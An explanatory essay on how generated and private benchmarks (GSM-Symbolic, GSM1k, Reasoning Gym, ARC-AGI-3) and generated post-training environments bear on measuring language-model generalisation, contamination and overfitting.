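Arbitrary facts are easier to remove from training data than skills. Pre-1931 text doesn't determine who won each later US presidential election, so a model that reliably names the winners must have had access to later information. But a model can learn a skill, such as solving mazes, from related text, so a developer who deleted every maze from a web corpus might have to keep removing related text and retraining the model, with no obvious point at which to stop.

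## Generated tests and generated training environments for language models

Evaluators can control how they make a model's tests even when they don't choose its training data. A program can generate questions for a language model just as it generates mazes for an agent. Developers now also use such programs in post-training, so part of a language model's training again consists of explicit tasks.

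### Turning a question into a template

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into templates. Each template specifies which names and numbers can change, the values each can take, and the conditions that keep the question and answer correct.

In one GSM8K question, James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the model must work out how many pages he writes in a year. A template could vary the name, the number of pages p, the number of friends f and the number of times per week k. The answer is then 52 × p × f × k, or 624 for the original numbers. Suppose a program picks one of 20 names, p from 2 to 6, f from 2 to 5 and k from 1 to 4, with every combination equally likely. It can produce 1,600 questions, each with a probability of 1 in 1,600. Any other question, such as one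 in which James takes August off, has probability zero.

Some templates need a condition on their values. For example, if the question gave the yearly total and asked for the length of each letter, the total would have to be a multiple of 52 × f × k for the answer to be a whole number.

Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 versions of each question and made 50 test sets, each containing one version of every question. They tested 25 models, and scores varied a good deal between sets. The gap between the best and worst set was more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini.

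If a model either mastered the reasoning in each template or failed to, it would get the same score on every set, so the spread in scores shows that success also depends on the particular names and numbers. But occasional slips could produce all the variation that Mirzadeh and colleagues found. A model with an 80 per cent chance of getting any question right would have a standard deviation of 4 points on sets of 100, and its best and worst scores over 50 sets would typically be about 18 points apart.

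For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the distribution of scores on the generated versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation. However, all 25 models answered the same 100 original questions. If the numbers in those questions happened to be slightly easier, most models would have scored higher on them without having seen them before.

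A template generator also allows precise error bars. If scores on the 50 sets have a standard deviation of 3 points, their average has a standard error of about 0.4 points. That standard error applies only to performance on these 100 templates. As evidence about school mathematics in general, the test still contains only 100 questions, however many versions of each the program produces. The templates also determine which kinds of difficulty the test includes. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer, accuracy fell by up to 65 per cent.

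Generators can vary much more than names and numbers. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of over 100 generators for algebra, logic, graph problems, games and other subjects, each with a program that marks the answers. Some settings change the structure of a problem or only its presentation. Others, such as the number of nodes in a graph, control difficulty, so an evaluator can measure how quickly performance declines as tasks get harder. For o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, the reported drop from the easy to the hard settings was 71.9 per cent on code and 33.8 per cent on graphs.

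Stojanovski and colleagues say that generating fresh tasks removes concerns about memorisation, because no two tasks are identical. This rules out memorised answers if the generator can produce enough different tasks. But their library of task generators is public, and a developer may have trained a model on thousands of tasks from it.

### Writing new questions and keeping them private

Another way to avoid published questions is to have people write new ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K. Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems, then wrote new ones of similar difficulty without help from a language model. They wrote 2,108 problems, of which 1,205 remained after checks on the answers and quality and a final selection to make the answers similar in size to GSM8K's. The researchers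 called this set GSM1k and kept it private.

They then checked how closely GSM1k matched GSM8K. Annotators asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved about the same number of problems from each set. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, also had similar scores on both, although they are probably too weak at mathematics for this to be strong evidence. Zhang and colleagues still caution that the sets are "not identically distributed", because no single process produced both.

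Models scored up to 8 per cent lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and most versions of Phi and Mistral showed a gap. Models that assigned higher probabilities to the GSM8K test questions tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that some of them had partly memorised the questions. The leading models of the time showed little or no gap. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

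Zhang and colleagues argue that their set is more varied than what a template can generate, because a template only produces variations of the same problem. But they can't draw another 1,205 problems from exactly the same distribution once these become known. To test commercial models, they had to send the questions to the developers' servers. They assumed that the developers wouldn't train on the questions, and held back a few additional problems in case they did.

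A small gap between a model's scores on GSM8K and GSM1k means that the model gained little from seeing the published questions, but it may still have trained on many similar ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that such training favours newer models on GSM8K. It would probably raise scores on both sets equally, so comparing them would not reveal it.

Templates also contain no information about how far the test is from a model's training data. If a developer added a million letter-writing problems to its training data, that distance would change, but the template's 1,600 questions, their probabilities and the error bars would stay the same. The template defines the distribution of the tests, and the evaluator can measure average performance on that distribution as precisely as the budget allows.

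### Games designed to be new

Evaluators who can't measure how far a test is from the training data can try to design one that is almost certain to be far from it. The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which François Chollet began in 2019, have this aim. The first two consist of grid puzzles in which a few examples illustrate a hidden rule. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduces a third, made up of small turn-based games.

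The player sees a 64×64 grid with up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People designed each game, avoiding words, numbers, cultural symbols and similarities to existing video games. The foundation tested every game on ten members of the public and considered only games that at least two of them finished.

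The score for a level depends on the number of actions:

level score = (actions by the human baseline / actions by the model)²

The human baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who completed it. A model that needs twice as many actions scores 25 per cent, and a cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. Later levels count for more in each game's average.

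The designers also had a practical test of whether two games were too similar. They compared the length of a single program that solves both games with the combined length of two programs that solve one each. If the single program was at least 50 per cent shorter, the games were probably not distinct enough.

This test is lenient. If each game needs at least 1,000 lines of code and the two share 900 of them, a program that solves both needs 1,100 lines. That is only 45 per cent shorter than the 2,000 lines in two separate programs, so the pair passes. On Chollet's measure, the second game would have a generalisation difficulty of about 0.1 for an agent that had mastered the first. If all the programs were as short as possible, a pair could fail only if solving both games took no more code than solving one. Real programs are rarely that short, so the test may have caught more pairs in practice.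 The test also compares games with each other, not with any model's training data.

### From 0.5 to 81 per cent in nine months

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, no frontier model scored above 1 per cent. The best was Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.50 per cent in the paper's April revision. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that its successor, Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also stayed below 1 per cent. Scores then rose quickly:

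| Model | Results published | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The December figures are less certain because they come from an article on a small technology news site, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

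A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every developer, and it carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best result on the Standard harness.

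So the benchmark partly measures how well a model keeps track of a long game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) similarly reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of one game after OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and condensed histories. No frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level of that game. The very low scores in March don't show how unfamiliar the games were, because a model with poor memory could also fail at a familiar game.

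### Public games, private games and lookalikes

The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private. It uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models over the internet and reserves the other 55 for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones, and the foundation chose them to involve different mechanics, which makes practice on the public games less useful. But a gap between public and private scores can't measure overfitting, as it could if the games had been split at random, because the difference in difficulty would produce a gap anyway.

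*ARC-AGI-3* describes two ways to get a misleadingly high score, one of which is "task-specific overfitting". Developers use their knowledge of the public games and then test on those same games. To show how easy this is, the foundation released a program that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves. The foundation never includes scores from the public games on its official leaderboard.

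In "domain-specific overfitting", developers prepare a system for this type of game in general, such as by training it on many generated lookalikes. Secrecy gives much less protection against this. The foundation believes it happened with the first two benchmarks, whether by accident or on purpose. A developer could ask a model to invent and solve new puzzles, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The developer could repeat this until millions of puzzles densely covered the range that the test draws on.

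As evidence, the paper cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor its colours, yet the model's reasoning correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta. This is good evidence that the model was trained on ARC material, but that material could have been the public puzzles and discussions of them, so the test doesn't show that Google generated millions of similar puzzles.

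The same question applies to the increase in ARC-AGI-3 scores. The foundation aims, "to the extent possible", to report only systems that were not specially prepared for the benchmark. It relies on developers for information about training, and in reporting Astra's results it doesn't discuss whether OpenAI trained the model on similar games.

Leaked games are another possible explanation, since commercial models play the semi-private set through their developers' servers. The competition results make leaks less likely to be the full explanation, because the foundation tests entries on the fully private games. According to Faisal, the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and all the winning systems can run offline. Teams built these entries specifically for ARC-AGI-3, so their scores fit the idea that preparing for this type of game helps a great deal.

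On the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. This efficiency also doesn't show whether Astra learns unfamiliar rules quickly or had practised on thousands of similar games, because both would produce the same style of play.

The rise shows that current systems can work out the rules and goals of games they very probably never saw in training. This is a considerable achievement, and ARC Prize calls it meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It is still unclear how much of the achievement was new to the models, because the benchmark's public release also gave developers a format to imitate. Testing the same models on newly written, equally unfamiliar games in an unrelated format would help to settle this. If scores fell sharply, preparation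 for ARC-AGI-3 would be the likely reason.

### Explicit tasks in post-training

A developer that trains a model on lookalike games has created a collection of explicit tasks. Developers now build such collections on a large scale for reinforcement learning. Each environment in a collection includes a situation, tools for the model and a way to check the outcome.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes training tasks from several sources. DeepSeek used an AI agent to build 1,827 environments for general tasks. The agent creates an environment, writes tools as functions, invents a task and generates a solution, adding tools if the existing ones aren't enough. For programming, DeepSeek collected millions of GitHub issues and the code changes made in response, and built working environments for them. For search tasks, it took obscure names from web pages and had AI agents write questions about them.

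The pipeline in *K2-Horizon* (2026) is closer to a maze generator. It starts with the name of a field, such as flight booking, and builds an environment with tools. It then draws a graph of which tools depend on others and samples tasks as paths through the graph. Suppose one tool finds a customer, a second uses the customer's number to find a booking, and two others use the booking number, one to change a seat and one to cancel the flight. A path through the customer, booking and cancellation tools becomes a task such as "cancel this customer's flight". Because every task follows the graph, none can require a tool that doesn't exist.

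Researchers now use templates to generate training problems as well as tests. To train Olmo 3 to use research tools, Ettinger and colleagues had GPT-5 write question templates, such as one about an author's most cited papers on a topic, and filled them in with real papers. *TRON* (2026) provides 520 environments for training models that read images. Each environment generates new problems and adjusts their difficulty during training.

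These collections define a task distribution to different degrees. With a program like those in TRON or Reasoning Gym, an evaluator can determine which tasks are possible and how likely each one is. An evaluator could count and search the 1,827 DeepSeek environments, but nobody can say what other tasks the language model that invented them might have produced. That model is also pretrained and has no defined training task distribution of its own.

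A published method for generating tasks may not be enough to reproduce them. *QUEST* (2026) offers an open, reproducible recipe for training research agents on synthetic tasks. If a language model writes the tasks, another team that follows such a recipe may get different ones. To know which tasks a particular model was trained on, an evaluator needs the tasks themselves or the program that generated them, with its settings and seeds.

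### Checks on a disclosed collection

If the developer discloses the collection, an evaluator can do much of what is possible with mazes for this stage of training. The evaluator can search for test items among the training tasks, as outsiders did when they found ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. With a generator, the evaluator can also draw new tasks from the training distribution. The difference between the model's scores on the training tasks and on the new tasks is a true generalisation gap.

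When the training tasks are defined, evaluators can also measure a test's coverage again. *MMVistaReason* (2026) publishes the mix of question types and difficulty in its reinforcement learning data. It measures difficulty by the share of attempts that an earlier version of the model got right, which averaged about 45 per cent for analytical problems and 50 per cent for real-world ones. An evaluator could check whether a test has a similar mix or concentrates on the easiest problems.

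Finally, an evaluator can hold out whole parts of the collection. In the flight-booking example, they could train the model only on paths without cancellation, then test whether it can cancel a flight. Stojanovski and colleagues held out entire subjects. They used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on algorithmic tasks but no algebra, and its accuracy on algebra rose from 23.8 to 52.9 per cent. They consider this strong evidence that reinforcement learning develops transferable reasoning.

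Even developers of open-data models rarely disclose all of their training data. Shi and colleagues listed OLMo 2's training data stage by stage for their membership inference benchmark, and found that its reinforcement learning used GSM8K, MATH and a set of instructions for which a program can check whether the model complied. But they had to infer from a code repository's documentation that the smallest model went through one extra round of training on MATH.

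### What the model brings to reinforcement learning

These checks all measure how far a task is from the reinforcement learning tasks, but a task can be far from those and still be close to something in the pretraining data. The Qwen model had certainly been trained on algebra before Stojanovski and colleagues trained it on algorithmic tasks. It may have learned a general method of reasoning from those tasks, or become better at using algebra it had already learned.

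The GitHub tasks have the same weakness. An evaluator could hold back 1,000 of DeepSeek's software problems from reinforcement learning and use them as a test. But the original problems and their solutions were on the public web, so the pretraining data could easily contain them.

Earlier training matters so much because reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of answers a model could already give. The task collection and its rewards determine how the probabilities change, but the starting probabilities come from earlier training.

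The same generated tasks can improve one model much more than another. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models of similar size on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks, then tested them on MATH. Qwen's score rose from 48.5 to 58.2 per cent after 600 training steps, while Llama's rose only from 45.1 to 46.2 after 800. The standard errors were below 0.7 points, so the difference in gains is unlikely to be chance. Because the generators were the same, it probably comes mostly from what each model had learned before. An evaluator could not have predicted it from a complete list of the generated tasks alone.

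Developers also now use explicit tasks before the final stage of training. K2-Horizon's developers use some of their generated workplace tasks in midtraining, and the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes automatically generated data for every stage of its agent's training. *Reasoning Core* (2026) discusses an established approach that trains models on generated problems before they learn from broader text. An evaluator who examined only the reinforcement learning data would miss the data from earlier stages. Even if a developer disclosed every generated task from every stage, the task distribution of the web text would remain undefined.

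### Training against a public generator

One objection to disclosing generators is that developers can then train on the questions they produce. If a test uses the letter-writing template and the template's rules are public, a developer can generate all 1,600 questions and train the model on the answers.

Keeping the seed secret hides which questions the test will use, but this doesn't help when there are so few possible questions, because a million random draws would almost certainly include all of them. Secrecy works much better when the generator can produce many different tasks. With a trillion equally likely tasks, a million training tasks and a thousand secret test tasks would share an average of only 0.001 tasks. A high score would then require the model to generalise to new tasks from the generator.

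Even with a hidden seed, a developer can train on the generator itself, and the score would then reflect how well the model handles a distribution it has practised. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the test. An airline that wants a model to manage bookings may be happy with one that trained on every kind of booking task, but the same score is very weak evidence of how the model copes with unfamiliar software.

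Evaluators can respond by hiding the generator too, or by writing tests that no public generator produces, as with GSM1k and ARC-AGI-3. This prevents developers from training on the exact test distribution, although they can still imitate whatever they know about its format. However, outsiders can't check which tasks the test includes, how often each kind comes up or whether the marking is right, so they have to trust the organisation that runs it.

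Evaluators can compromise by keeping a test secret for a limited time. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k when three open-source models from different families reached 95 per cent, or in June 2025 if that came first. Publication allows others to check old results, but the evaluators then need a new test. A hidden generator would make the test easier to replace, since a new seed produces new questions, but each set sent to a developer's servers reveals something about the generator.

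Evaluators could also publish the generator and give every model the same amount of training on it before the test, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose to correct for unequal preparation. A generator makes this easy because it can supply as many training tasks as needed and still produce new ones for the test. The models would still differ in their pretraining, which is mostly unknown.
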